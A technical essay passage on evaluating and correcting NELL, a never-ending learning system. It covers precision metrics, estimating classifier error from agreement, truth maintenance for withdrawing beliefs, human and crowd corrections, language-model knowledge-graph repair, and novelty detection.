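Mitchell and colleagues scored each version by mean average precision, which rewards a system for putting its correct predictions near the top. To calculate the average precision of one list, go down it and, at each correct prediction, note the share of predictions so far that are correct. Then average those shares. If a list of five has correct predictions in places 1, 2 and 4, its score is

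(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92.

If the three correct predictions rank third, fourth and fifth, the score is only 0.48, although the number of correct predictions is the same. The mean average precision is the mean of these scores over the 31 categories and relations.

The score rose over the period, but Mitchell and colleagues' graph of it runs only from 0.25 to 0.6, so there was still a lot of room for improvement at the end. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the predictions were correct. There are very few planets, for example, so most of a list of 1,000 predicted planets has to be wrong, and NELL's errors included "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". A version of NELL that ranked the real planets first could still score well.

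The knowledge base grew at the same time. By July 2017 it held about 117 million beliefs, but NELL assigned high confidence to only 3.81 million of them, or 3%. The other 97% are better described as candidates. Even the 3.81 million had only passed NELL's own test. The evaluation suggests that the statements passing this test were better than before, but it doesn't give their precision.

This improvement is compatible with the fall in precision from 90% to 57% during the prototype's first 67 days. The earlier figures measure the precision of the beliefs added in each period, which can fall even if the system gets better at reading, because it has already found the easy beliefs. The later evaluation compared versions of the system by how well they ranked their predictions.

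NELL itself had also changed, with more components, more text and the ability to delete beliefs. People had also given it more feedback, marking 85,088 of its beliefs as wrong during the first 802 iterations, an average of 1,467 a month. A large burst of this feedback came between iterations 100 and 177, and the earliest version evaluated, from iteration 166, came near the end of it. The rising curve therefore starts after people had already done much of the early correction.

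Mitchell and colleagues excluded every prediction that people had ever given feedback on, so the corrections could not raise the scores directly. But NELL's components had trained on the corrected knowledge base, which presumably improved their other predictions. The evaluation is good evidence that NELL improved with human correction and an expanding design, but weaker evidence that the learning loop would have improved by itself, though the score kept rising in later years, when people gave less feedback.

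The test's design leaves other doubts. All versions up to November 2014 read the web as it was in that month, but those from November 2015 and November 2016 read the web of their own time. If the later web was easier to read, that would explain some of the last part of the rise. New software components may also account for some of the rise, if each version ran the programs of its day. If all the versions ran the same programs, the rise came from the growing knowledge base.

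The 31 categories and relations all came from the initial ontology, so the test didn't cover the relations that NELL added later, and it covered only the most confident predictions. For ranks 101 to 1,000 of a single list, 20 judgements give a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points, so the average over all 31 lists is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

Etzioni (2018), in *Technical perspective*, a commentary published with the paper in *Communications of the ACM*, praised NELL as exploratory research but asked what the end state of its learning is, what it is unable to learn, and what architecture would overcome those limits. Etzioni also observed that NELL still could not take on increasingly difficult tasks over time, and asked what the next steps should be. The evaluation doesn't answer any of these questions, since a rising score on a fixed set of categories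 and relations could still plateau a few years later.

Etzioni also asked whether someone could rebuild NELL so that an iteration takes seconds instead of days. This would help with measurement, because researchers could run the system many times with different seeds or promotion rules and compare the curves.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Evaluating all 754 of NELL's categories and relations at 350 judgements each would have taken about 264,000 judgements. NELL's designers therefore looked for a way to estimate accuracy from how often its classifiers agree, which the system can measure for itself.

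Suppose classifiers i and j answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phrase names a city, and are wrong on shares eᵢ and eⱼ of them. Since there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong on a share eᵢⱼ of the questions, their agreement rate is

aᵢⱼ = 1 − eᵢ − eⱼ + 2eᵢⱼ.

Measuring aᵢⱼ requires a large number of phrases, but nobody has to know the right answers. If the classifiers make mistakes independently, eᵢⱼ equals eᵢeⱼ, and the equation becomes

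2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

Two classifiers are not enough, because this is one equation with two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% fits error rates of 10% and 20%, but also 0% and 26%. As Platanios, Blum and Mitchell showed in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), a third classifier solves the problem by providing three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that contain e₁ and dividing by the other one gives

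(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

For example, suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of phrases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of 2a − 1 are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. If classifier 1 is better than chance, 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and its error rate e₁ is 10%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 1 − 2e₂ = 0.6 and 1 − 2e₃ = 0.4, so e₂ is 20% and e₃ is 30%.

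This result is useful for a never-ending learner, which has plenty of unlabelled text and several classifiers for every category. But it depends on the classifiers making independent errors, and NELL's components learned from the same beliefs.

### When classifiers share mistakes

The formula can give wrong error rates when classifiers make the same mistakes. As an extreme case, suppose classifiers 1 and 2 are identical and wrong on 20% of phrases, while classifier 3 errs independently on 30%. The first two always agree, and each agrees with the third on 62% of phrases. The formula gives (1 − 2e₁)² = 1 × 0.24/0.24 = 1, so the estimated error rate of the identical classifiers is zero. Every disagreement is then counted as an error by the third, whose estimated error rate is 38% instead of 30%.

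The estimates are also too favourable if the first two classifiers share only some of their mistakes. In this table, their true error rate is always 20% and that of the third classifier is always 30%:

| Correlation between errors of 1 and 2 | Agreement of 1 and 2 | Estimated error rate of 1 and 2 | Estimated error rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 14% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 9% | 35% |
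| 1 | 100% | 0% | 38% |

The independent classifier's estimated accuracy keeps falling. A builder who relied on these estimates would wrongly trust it less, although it is the only classifier that could reveal the others' shared mistakes.

Sometimes the equations show that the errors cannot be independent. If the agreement rates are 90%, 90% and 80%, for example, the first classifier's estimated error rate is −1.6%, which is impossible. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses impossible results from a more detailed set of equations to reject groups of classifiers whose errors are too closely related. The estimates from the remaining groups were sometimes within 1% of the truth, but even slight correlations were still difficult to handle.

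By contrast, an evaluation that treats the majority's answer as correct always gives possible error rates, so readers cannot tell from them when its assumptions have failed. The agreement equations don't expose the problem with the two identical classifiers either, since 0%, 0% and 38% are all possible error rates.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested the equations on 15 of NELL's categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases for each. They used the labels only to check the estimated error rates. When they assumed that three classifiers made errors independently, the estimates were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some were impossible. According to the labels, two of NELL's classifiers were wrong together, on average, roughly nine times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

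They therefore replaced the assumption with a preference. Their method considers every set of error rates that fits the observed agreement, and chooses the one in which errors are as close to independent as possible. It does this by minimizing

Σ (e_A − product of the individual error rates in A)²,

where A runs over all groups of two or more classifiers and e_A is the share of questions on which everyone in the group is wrong. Some such preference is necessary because there are more unknowns than equations. Four classifiers, for example, give 11 equations for 15 unknowns.

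With four classifiers, the estimates were off by 0.49 points on average, and by 0.82 points when the method had just 50 unlabelled phrases per category. It also ranked the four classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. The estimates were less accurate for classifiers that matched brain scans to passages of a story, off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four.

The method still fails when two classifiers are identical. Error rates of 0%, 0% and 38% fit all the agreement rates without any dependence between the classifiers' errors, so the method selects them. It can correct for some shared mistakes if the pattern of agreement among several classifiers reveals them, but it can't detect that two classifiers are copies.

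Two later papers took other approaches. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) model each classifier as reversing the true answer with a certain probability. They estimate the true answers and these probabilities together. One version of their model groups categories in which the classifiers behave alike, which helps when there is little data. All versions beat the 2014 method on NELL's data.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) add the logical constraints of the ontology. If one classifier accepts a phrase as a city and another accepts it as an animal, at least one of them is wrong, even if all the classifiers for each category agree with one another. Without these constraints, the new method's estimates on the 2014 data were off by 0.37 points, while estimates based on trusting the majority were off by 0.47. The 2014 method was off by 2.60 in their rerun, much more than the 0.49 in the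 original paper, so such small differences evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

Constraints made the estimates more accurate in two larger tests with 553,940 phrases and six classifiers. For each category, Platanios, Poon and colleagues added up how far the six estimated error rates were from the true ones. In a test with seven mutually exclusive categories, this total averaged 15.2 points with constraints (about 2.5 per classifier), 23.8 with majority voting and 26.0 with the 2014 method (about 4.3 per classifier). In the other test, which used a larger set of related categories, the averages were 18.0, 30.3 and 35.0, in the same order.

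### A low error rate can hide poor precision

In the same two tests, Platanios, Poon and colleagues also measured how well each method identified the true members of a category. They used the area under the precision–recall curve, which is similar to average precision and has a maximum of 1. The best method scored only 0.51 in the first test and 0.62 in the second, although it estimated the classifiers' error rates to within about 3 points.

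The likely reason is that most phrases don't belong to any given category, so a classifier can have a low error rate just by rejecting most phrases. Suppose 100 phrases out of 1,000 are cities. A classifier misses 40 of them and wrongly accepts 45 of the other 900. Its error rate is 8.5%, but only 60 of the 105 phrases it accepts are cities, so its precision is 57%. Precision is the figure needed to judge whether the stored beliefs are true.

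Rare categories also make errors coincide. Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates and, among cities and among other phrases, a mistake by one classifier makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Both will miss 16 of the 100 cities and wrongly accept about 2 of the other phrases, so they are both wrong on 1.8% of phrases. If their errors were independent across all phrases, that figure would be only 0.7% (8.5% × 8.5%). With three such classifiers, the agreement equations would therefore estimate each one's error rate at 7.2% instead of 8.5%.

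Corrada-Emmanuel accepts the general agreement equations but argues that the 2014 solution for independent classifiers is wrong because shared errors cannot be split into products the way it does. The example with cities suggests how serious this is in practice. The products are right if each classifier is equally likely to be wrong about members and non-members, and they become less accurate as these two error rates differ more. The two rates usually differ greatly in a category with few members.

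Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this by estimating the two error rates separately. They code each answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and measure the covariance of each pair of classifiers, which is how far their answers vary together. If the classifiers err independently once the true answer is known, then

covariance of i and j = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

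Here b is the share of members minus the share of non-members, and πᵢ is the average of classifier i's accuracy on members and its accuracy on non-members. In the city example, b is −0.8 and π is 0.775, so the covariance is 0.36 × 0.55², or about 0.11.

The equation has the same product form as the one for agreement, with b as an additional unknown. Jaffe and colleagues find b from how the classifiers vary in groups of three. They can then calculate how many members each classifier recognizes and how many non-members it wrongly accepts, from which a builder can work out its precision. The error in these estimates is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples. But the method still assumes that classifiers don't share mistakes for any other reason, such as having learned from the same false belief.

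### Consistency and correctness

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an autonomous learner can detect only whether its knowledge is consistent, never whether it is correct. Suppose NELL uses a rule to infer that a company belongs to a particular sector, then finds text that seems to confirm it. The rule and NELL's reading of the text may both be right, or they may both be wrong in ways that agree, and NELL can't tell which from the match.

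In the agreement equations, replacing every error rate e with 1 − e changes the sign of each factor 1 − 2e, so the product of any two factors stays the same. Three classifiers that are wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time therefore have the same agreement rates as three that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. No amount of unlabelled text can distinguish the two cases, so every method described above assumes, in some form, that most of the classifiers are better than chance.

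That assumption is usually safe for a whole category, but it can fail for part of one. If several classifiers had learned NELL's mistaken rule that phrases ending in "layer" are sports positions, they would agree on "cloud layer" and be wrong about most such phrases, while still doing well on the category overall. An average error rate would not show which group of beliefs was bad.

Training classifiers to agree can also weaken their agreement as evidence of accuracy, because the agreement is then partly a product of the training. Mitchell notes that two classifiers with independent errors can learn a category from unlabelled data by training to agree with each other, but that a third is needed to calculate how accurate they are. NELL used agreement to constrain its learning. Anyone who also wants to use agreement to measure accuracy should keep at least one classifier out of that training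 and train it on labels that people have checked.

This is why even a small amount of evidence from outside the system is useful. The two identical classifiers seem to make no errors but are wrong on 20% of phrases, and even millions of unlabelled phrases could not reveal this. A person who checks 20 of their answers at random has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of finding at least one mistake.

Outside evidence can also make the unlabelled data more useful. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) fits a statistical model to the scores that several classifiers give to each example. The unlabelled examples show how the scores fall into groups, and the labelled ones help to show which answer each group corresponds to, so the method doesn't have to rely on agreement between the classifiers alone. With 20 to 100 labelled examples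 and 1,000 unlabelled ones, its estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled examples alone. The tests covered hospital records, online comments, molecules and two kinds of text classification.

None of those tests involved a system that retrains on its own answers, so the gain may be smaller for a never-ending learner. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source. In an open environment, last year's labels may be a poor guide to what the system reads today, so builders need to keep collecting new ones.

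The work is large but feasible. Twenty random checks for each of NELL's 4,100 learning tasks would take 82,000 judgements, slightly fewer than the 85,088 corrections people gave NELL during its first 802 iterations. Those corrections are of little use for estimating precision, because nearly all concern beliefs that somebody had noticed were wrong. Without a record of how many correct beliefs people looked at and left alone, nobody can calculate what share of the total was true.

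## How to correct and withdraw beliefs

Finding a false belief is of little use unless the system can remove it and any beliefs derived from it. NELL's prototype never demoted a belief, so it could do neither. In the later version, Mitchell and colleagues let every reading and inference component propose deletions as well as additions. In each iteration, the Knowledge Integrator recorded these proposals and set the confidence of each belief.

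A deletion still took time to take full effect, because its consequences spread only one step per iteration. Suppose NELL falsely believes that a bakery makes cars. It infers that the bakery competes with Toyota, and from this that the bakery belongs to the automobile sector. When NELL deletes the first belief, it reconsiders the second immediately but the third only in the next iteration. At two and a half days per iteration, a conclusion five steps from the mistake remains for about ten more days. Meanwhile, the components may learn from that conclusion and find new support for the deleted belief.

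### Keeping track of reasons

A system can withdraw the consequences of a mistake at once if it has recorded which beliefs rest on which. Doyle (1978), in *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, describes a component that does this for problem-solving programs. It stores each belief with one or more justifications, and each justification has two lists:

(IN: beliefs the system must hold; OUT: beliefs the system must not hold).

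A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise. The system has no reason to hold an "out" belief, but the belief may still be true.

The OUT list lets a system hold beliefs by default. For example, a learner could accept what its text patterns find as long as "a person has rejected this" is out. A rejection then takes the belief out, and the system re-examines everything that depended on it. If someone cancels a mistaken rejection, the belief returns without anyone re-entering it.

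Suppose a learner like NELL has misread some pages about sport in Chicago and believes that the Cubs, a baseball team, play basketball. A person rejects this. In this invented case, the system's records list five things that used the belief:

| What used the belief | Its reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Maddux plays basketball | He plays for the Cubs, and athletes play their team's sport | Withdrawn |
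| Chuck Connors plays basketball | The same reasoning from the Cubs, and again from the Boston Celtics | Kept |
| The pattern "X fans and other Y fans" | It occurred with two accepted pairs, Cubs–basketball and Bulls–basketball | Withdrawn |
| The White Sox play basketball | Four patterns, including the one above | Candidate again |
| The rule that teams from Chicago play basketball | It held for four of six teams | Kept, with a lower probability |

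Connors did play for both teams, so the second justification is enough. The pattern is removed because NELL's pattern learner requires at least two accepted examples. Removing it leaves the White Sox with three patterns, and under the prototype's formula their score falls from 0.9375 to 0.875, below the 0.9 needed for promotion.

The difference between "out" and "false" affects the probability of the rule about Chicago. Before the correction, the rule held for the Cubs, White Sox, Bulls and Sky but not for the Bears and Blackhawks, so its probability was 67%. Now the Cubs count against it because a person has said that they don't play basketball. The White Sox count neither for nor against it, because the belief about them has only lost its support. The rule therefore holds for two teams out of five, or 40%.

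The pattern and the belief that the White Sox play basketball are harder to remove than the table suggests, because each supports the other. Once the learner had accepted the belief, it counted the team as another example of the pattern. After the Cubs are removed, the pattern still seems to have two examples, the Bulls and the White Sox, and the belief about the White Sox still seems to have four patterns supporting it.

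Doyle gives a similar case from algebra. If X + Y = 4, a program can derive Y = 3 from X = 1, and X = 1 from Y = 3. When both values lose their original support, each still appears justified by the other. The system therefore holds a belief only if its reasons lead back to a starting point without circular reasoning. For a learner that reads, the starting points would be its seeds, the text of its sources and people's judgements. This check is essential in bootstrapping, where the learner regularly uses patterns to find names and then uses those names to confirm the patterns.

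### What if nobody knows which belief is wrong?

Often the system finds a contradiction and has to work out for itself which belief to withdraw. Doyle's program traces the contradiction back to the assumptions that led to it, records that they cannot all be true, and withdraws one. It treats ordinary deductions as correct and only assumptions as possibly wrong. This doesn't suit a learner whose rules are right only nine times out of ten. Its builder would have to list each use of a learned rule as an assumption too.

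The contradiction also doesn't show which assumption is false. Doyle's longer account, *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), outlines how a program could use rules to guide its choice of beliefs. A never-ending learner could reasonably base such rules on the precision of each source, provided that precision is measured by audits and not from the learner's own beliefs.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) proposes a system that does not have to choose immediately. It labels each belief with the sets of assumptions from which the belief follows. "Chuck Connors plays basketball" would have one set that includes the misreading about the Cubs and another that includes what the learner read about the Celtics. To see whether the belief survives when an assumption is withdrawn, the program only has to check whether the belief has a set without that assumption.

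In one of de Kleer's examples, b follows from assumption A, d follows from assumption C, and e needs both assumptions. If b and d turn out to conflict, the program marks the combination of A and C as impossible and loses only e. It keeps b under A and d under C. If A and C stand for trust in two web pages, a learner could go on using both pages until it had evidence about which was wrong, but until then it should not train on b and d together.

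The disadvantage is that there can be many sets. A conclusion with three premises, each with four independent sources, can have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sets, and a conclusion drawn from it may multiply that number again. A builder can keep the number down with broader assumptions, such as one for each website instead of one for each sentence, but then a single bad sentence casts doubt on the whole site.

### Why retraining is harder to undo

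An explicit inference has a short list of premises, whereas a trained classifier's answer depends a little on every example in its training data. Suppose a simple classifier judges names by their endings, and 39 of the 50 known names ending in "cookies" are on its list of baked goods. It then gives any new name with that ending a probability of 78%, just above the 75% minimum that NELL's prototype required from its classifier of names.

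Two of the 39 names are false. If a person rejects only one of them, the probability falls to 76% and the classifier still makes all the same proposals. If a person rejects both, the probability falls to 74% and the classifier makes none of those proposals. A program that checked the consequences of each mistake separately would find none, although the two mistakes together led to all of those proposals.

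NELL's pattern learner accepts at most five new patterns per category in each round, so a name wrongly assigned to a category can lift a bad pattern into the top five and push out a good one. If the system records its reasons for accepting each pattern, it can later remove the bad one, but it can restore the good one only if it also recorded the patterns it rejected.

NELL avoided part of this difficulty by retraining its components on the current knowledge base in every iteration, so a false belief was no longer a training example once NELL had deleted it. But names that NELL had accepted because of the old classifier could remain in the knowledge base, and training on them would lead the new classifier to make much the same mistake.

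One remedy is to restore a copy of the knowledge base from before the error and relearn everything since. For an error 100 iterations old, that would have taken NELL about 250 days. It is quicker to retrain the affected component without the false belief and everything derived from it, then use the retrained component to rescore the beliefs it has supported since the error. This requires a record of which examples went into each version of each component. If the error has spread to several components, the builder has to correct them together, because otherwise one may reintroduce false beliefs that were removed from another.

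### Where people should spend their time

In NELL's prototype, people screened only the inference rules, and they rejected 8% of them. One rejected rule listed by Carlson and colleagues would have given New York as the location of any blog in the media business, with a probability of 0.62.

Only 12% of the approved rules implied any candidates that other rules had not, but those rules implied an average of 69.5 new candidates each. With about 61 approved rules, each run had about seven productive rules, which together implied some 500 new candidates. It would therefore make sense to count the new candidates each rule would add before people review it, and to have them study the few productive rules closely.

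Later, people mostly marked individual beliefs as wrong, about 2.4 times a month for each category or relation. A drifting learner can make mistakes much faster than that. The prototype accepted an estimated 32,700 false beliefs in its last 22 iterations, which took about three weeks. At the later average of 1,467 corrections a month, people would have needed about 22 months to remove them one at a time.

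Judging patterns can be much faster than judging beliefs one by one. Carlson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people labelled features, such as text patterns, considerably faster than they labelled single examples. Suppose one bad pattern has produced 200 beliefs, of which 160 are false. At five seconds each, a person needs about 17 minutes to check them all. A person who instead checks five at random, and rejects the pattern if at least three are false, needs 25 seconds and makes the right decision 94% of the time.

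Rejecting that pattern also removes its support from 40 true beliefs. The system can use dependency records to keep the ones that have enough other evidence. If a pattern is right half the time, it's better to lower its weight than to reject it.

Individual facts are worth reviewing when many other beliefs depend on them. The system can count how many beliefs, patterns and rules would change if a belief were false, and ask reviewers about the beliefs with the highest counts. Their answers are more useful if they include a reason. For example, NELL wrongly listed "cloud layer" as a sports position. Marking it as wrong corrects only that belief, but telling NELL that the ending "layer" is poor evidence affects every supposed position with that ending. Reviewers also need a way to mark a fact as out of date, because deleting it would lose the record that it was once true.

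### When the correction is wrong

In the first two years, project members gave NELL most of its feedback. Later, most came from website visitors and Twitter followers. Opening a system to the public brings in more corrections, but some will be mistaken, and the proportion of mistaken ones tends to rise as the knowledge base improves.

Suppose visitors recognize 90% of the false beliefs they see and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. If 70% of the beliefs are true, visitors who review 1,000 beliefs reject 270 false ones and 35 true ones, so 89% of their corrections are right. If 95% are true, they reject 45 false ones and about 48 true ones, so more than half of their corrections are wrong.

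Requiring two visitors to agree raises the share of good corrections in the second case to 94%, if the visitors make mistakes independently. Their mistakes won't be independent if they share a popular misconception or are working together to damage the system. It helps to store each correction, with its author, in the same way as any other reason for or against a belief. If someone turns out to be unreliable, the system can then cancel all of that person's corrections and restore the beliefs those corrections removed.

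Wikidata, a public knowledge base that anyone can edit, is constantly vandalized. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych and Baeza-Yates (2025) convert every edit, whether to a fact or to text, into plain language and use a multilingual language model to judge whether it is vandalism. Their detector outperformed the one Wikidata was using. A filter like this can hold back a suspicious correction for review, but it may miss sincere mistakes because they can look normal.

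### Can language models do the repairs?

Researchers have automated the detection of errors more than their correction. According to *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026), most earlier work on errors in DBpedia, a large public knowledge base, left the corrections to people. The paper's method of validating and recovering statements produced sets in which up to 98% of the statements were correct. That accuracy is good enough for many uses, but it applies to selected sets of statements, and repairing a whole knowledge base is harder.

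There are usually several ways to remove a contradiction, but most of them are wrong. Terdalkar, Bonifati and Mauri (2025), in *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models*, tested this on artificial medical records in which a patient takes a drug, the drug contains an ingredient, and the patient is allergic to that ingredient. Deleting any one of these three facts removes the contradiction. They had planted the errors themselves, so they knew which fact was false.

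Six language models removed the conflict in 42% to 74% of cases on average, depending on the model. The highest accuracy in any set-up was only 38%, while choosing one of the three facts at random would give 33%. In all but two cases in one set-up, Microsoft's phi4 proposed deleting the fact that the patient was taking the drug. This made the records consistent but removed true information that a doctor would need. Other failures included unnecessary changes, invented changes, and lists of options where the researchers had asked for a decision.

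A model could also reach the correct repair by luck. DeepSeek's model once deleted the false ingredient because doing so would end the conflict, without considering whether the drug really contained it. These models were small enough to run on a laptop, and the best current ones may well know more about drugs. But even a model with more medical knowledge can't infer from it whether a particular patient has an allergy, so some repairs will always need evidence from outside the knowledge base.

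In *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair*, Lin, Fierro and colleagues (2026) use data about equipment and sensors in buildings to study when a repair program should consult outside documents. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) had small and commercial language models judge 13,530 facts, either from memory or with web documents. The documents improved the results only some of the time and raised processing costs. Letting several models vote did not consistently beat using one. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough to validate real knowledge bases.

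Programs that examine only the connections within a knowledge base need fewer resources. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes one that learns to distinguish stored statements from artificially corrupted versions of them. But like NELL's consistency checks, such programs cannot establish whether the knowledge base is accurate, as Shami and colleagues point out. They are also likely to miss false beliefs that support one another.

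It also matters whether a system corrects an error before using it. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes a research program that builds a knowledge graph as it reads and corrects or deletes a connection when new evidence contradicts it. Of the 6,014 statements that a language model extracted in the first round, 2.4%, or about 144, did not properly match their source. The program used only seven of these to choose its searches before correcting them. This is a strong result for short research tasks, but it covers only mistakes in reading, so a statement that accurately repeats a false source would not count as an error.

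Sources also change after the system has read them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that public data sets used to train language models still contain errors from European laws and internet standards that have since been corrected, and from scientific papers that have since been retracted. A model trained on such data may therefore confirm a false belief that the original publisher has already withdrawn. A learner that stores the address and date of each source can at least check the current version.

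*Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025), which presents a team of language-model agents for detecting errors, reports that about 600,000 statements in NELL, or 26% of the total, are incorrect. The percentage matches the estimate for the NELL prototype's first 67 days, but 26% of the prototype's 242,453 beliefs is only about 63,000. Someone seems to have applied the 2010 error rate to a much larger, later version of NELL.

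## How to cope with new kinds of things and facts that change

A belief can become false after a learner has correctly accepted it. Suppose a learner believes that a coach works for one basketball team, then finds a page that lists the coach with another. The old belief may have expired, in which case the learner should give it an end date. Or the page may be wrong, and the learner should trust its source less. If a whole website suddenly conflicts with the learner's beliefs, the site's layout may have changed, so that the learner's patterns now pick out the wrong names. The learner should then test those patterns again before relying on them. The second team may also play a basketball video game, and the ontology may have no category for such teams. If so, the learner should abstain, which means storing the statement without assigning the team to a category.

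These four cases can look the same at first, and the wrong response can make things worse. For example, a learner that treats every contradiction as a mistake in the source will reject accurate reports that a fact has changed.

### Recognizing an unknown kind of thing

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of categories will put anything new into one of them. Dietterich and his colleagues at Oregon State University trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups. But nets pulled from streams also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the program assigned each to one of the 54 groups. The researchers tried rejecting images when the program's confidence was low. The program still rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects when the confidence threshold was set to make these two error rates equal.

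An anomaly detector compares a new item x with the training examples and gives it a score A(x), which is higher the less x resembles them. One simple score is the distance to the nearest training example:

A(x) = min d(x, xᵢ), over all training examples xᵢ.

If A(x) is above a threshold τ, the system rejects the item. Otherwise the classifier labels it. A lower threshold catches more novel items but also rejects more known ones. In a test that Dietterich described in 2017, the detector trained only on the letters A and B, so C to Z were novel. To miss fewer than 5% of the novel letters, it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs.

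That would be unacceptable for a program that has to identify every insect in a sample, but it may be acceptable for one that reads the web. Suppose 40 of 1,000 names belong to no known category. A detector with these error rates accepts 480 of the 960 known names and two of the novel ones, so the share of accepted names that are bound to be misclassified falls from 4% to 0.4%. The learner will probably encounter many of the 480 known names it rejected again in clearer contexts. However, only 38 of the 518 rejected names are novel, so they are a poor source of new categories without further sorting.

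Neural networks did not solve the problem. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reported a test on photographs with 80 known classes and 20 novel ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random novel item gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two detectors based on distances between the network's internal features scored 0.51 and 0.44. A method based on the network's output scores did better, at 0.72. For each class k, the network computes

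ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the image and wⱼₖ is how much that feature counts towards class k. The method rejects an image if even its highest class score is low. In other tests it reached between 0.73 and 0.91.

Dietterich argues that such networks respond to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. In one experiment, images from known classes lay far from the centre of the network's feature space, while most novel images stayed near the centre, so methods that look for outliers failed. If he is right, the network would recognize an elephant with wings as an ordinary elephant, because it has no feature for the wings, and might reject a normal elephant partly hidden behind a tree.

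A text learner could fail in the same way. NELL classified computer scientists from other fields as machine learning authors. A detector that looks for missing familiar features would probably have made the same mistake, because people write about both groups in much the same words.

Dietterich expected foundation models, which are trained on very broad data, to help by supplying features for most of what people know about. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025), a student project, tested three networks on small photographs from six known classes and four unknown ones. When set to catch 95% of the unknown images, two convolutional networks also rejected 85% to 95% of the known ones. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, rejected 38% to 52%. This is a clear improvement, but the unknown classes were everyday animals and vehicles, so CLIP had almost certainly been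 trained on images of them, even though the small classifier on top of it had not. The benefit could be smaller for something that did not exist when the foundation model was trained.

Results can be much better when the kinds of thing differ clearly. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a program that identifies which language model is running an agent. With 20 known models and five unknown ones, and a threshold chosen to reject 5% of known cases, it detected 89.9% of the unknown cases. With five known models and 20 unknown ones, it detected at least 95.5%. This is probably because an unknown model is more likely to resemble a known one when more models are known. If so, a never-ending learner's threshold will need retesting as its ontology grows.

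### From detecting a change to coping with it

A system also has to act sensibly after a surprise. The US defence research agency DARPA studied this in its SAIL-ON programme. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in an agent's model of the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a test using Monopoly, in which the evaluators kept a library of about 45 to 50 changes to the game secret from the teams building the agents.

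Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe the agent that did best on most measures. In each trial it played 100 games against three simpler agents, and the evaluators introduced one lasting change during the series. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm beforehand. The three figures in each cell are for easy, medium and hard changes:

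| Change to the game | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| New values, such as rents | 90%, 90%, 75% | 70%, 94%, 62% |
| New arrangement of the board | 52%, 32%, 32% | 75%, 78%, 82% |
| New classes of objects or actions | 40%, 47%, 48% | 71%, 65%, 29% |

The agent chose its moves with a formula that included rents, dice probabilities and the size of each set of properties. When it observed a change in one of these, it put the new value into the formula. This worked well for quantities already in the formula, but badly for the hardest new classes, where the formula presumably had no term for what had changed. In those classes, another team's agent won more games (43%).

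The agent missed most medium and hard changes to the board's arrangement but won as often as before, so a learner can cope with some changes without noticing them. The win rates only roughly measure how well it adapted, because a change can make the game easier. That may be why the agent won 94% of its games after medium changes in values.

### Adding to the ontology

A learner that keeps meeting things it cannot describe needs new categories or relations. NELL could propose relations with a program called OntExt, which worked in three steps. For each pair of categories, such as drugs and diseases, it:

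1. collected sentences that mention a known member of each category, such as "Prozac may cause migraines";
2. grouped the phrases that connect the two names, treating each group as a possible relation;
3. used a trained classifier to filter out meaningless relations, after which people checked the rest.

*Discovering Relations between Noun Categories* (Mohamed, Hruschka and Mitchell, 2011) describes the grouping in detail. OntExt counted the pairs of names that occurred with both of two phrases. For example, "can cure" and "is a treatment for" both occur with Vioxx and arthritis. Phrases that share many pairs probably express the same relation. OntExt divided each count by the total for its phrase and gave less weight to phrases that overlap with nearly everything. It then sorted the phrases for each pair of categories into five groups. The 50 strongest pairs of names in a group became the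 seeds for the new relation, so nobody had to supply any.

OntExt also discarded phrases that occurred with fewer than three different members of either category. This removed "was engulfed in", which seemed to link many vehicles to a sports team because "flames" was confused with the Calgary Flames, a hockey team.

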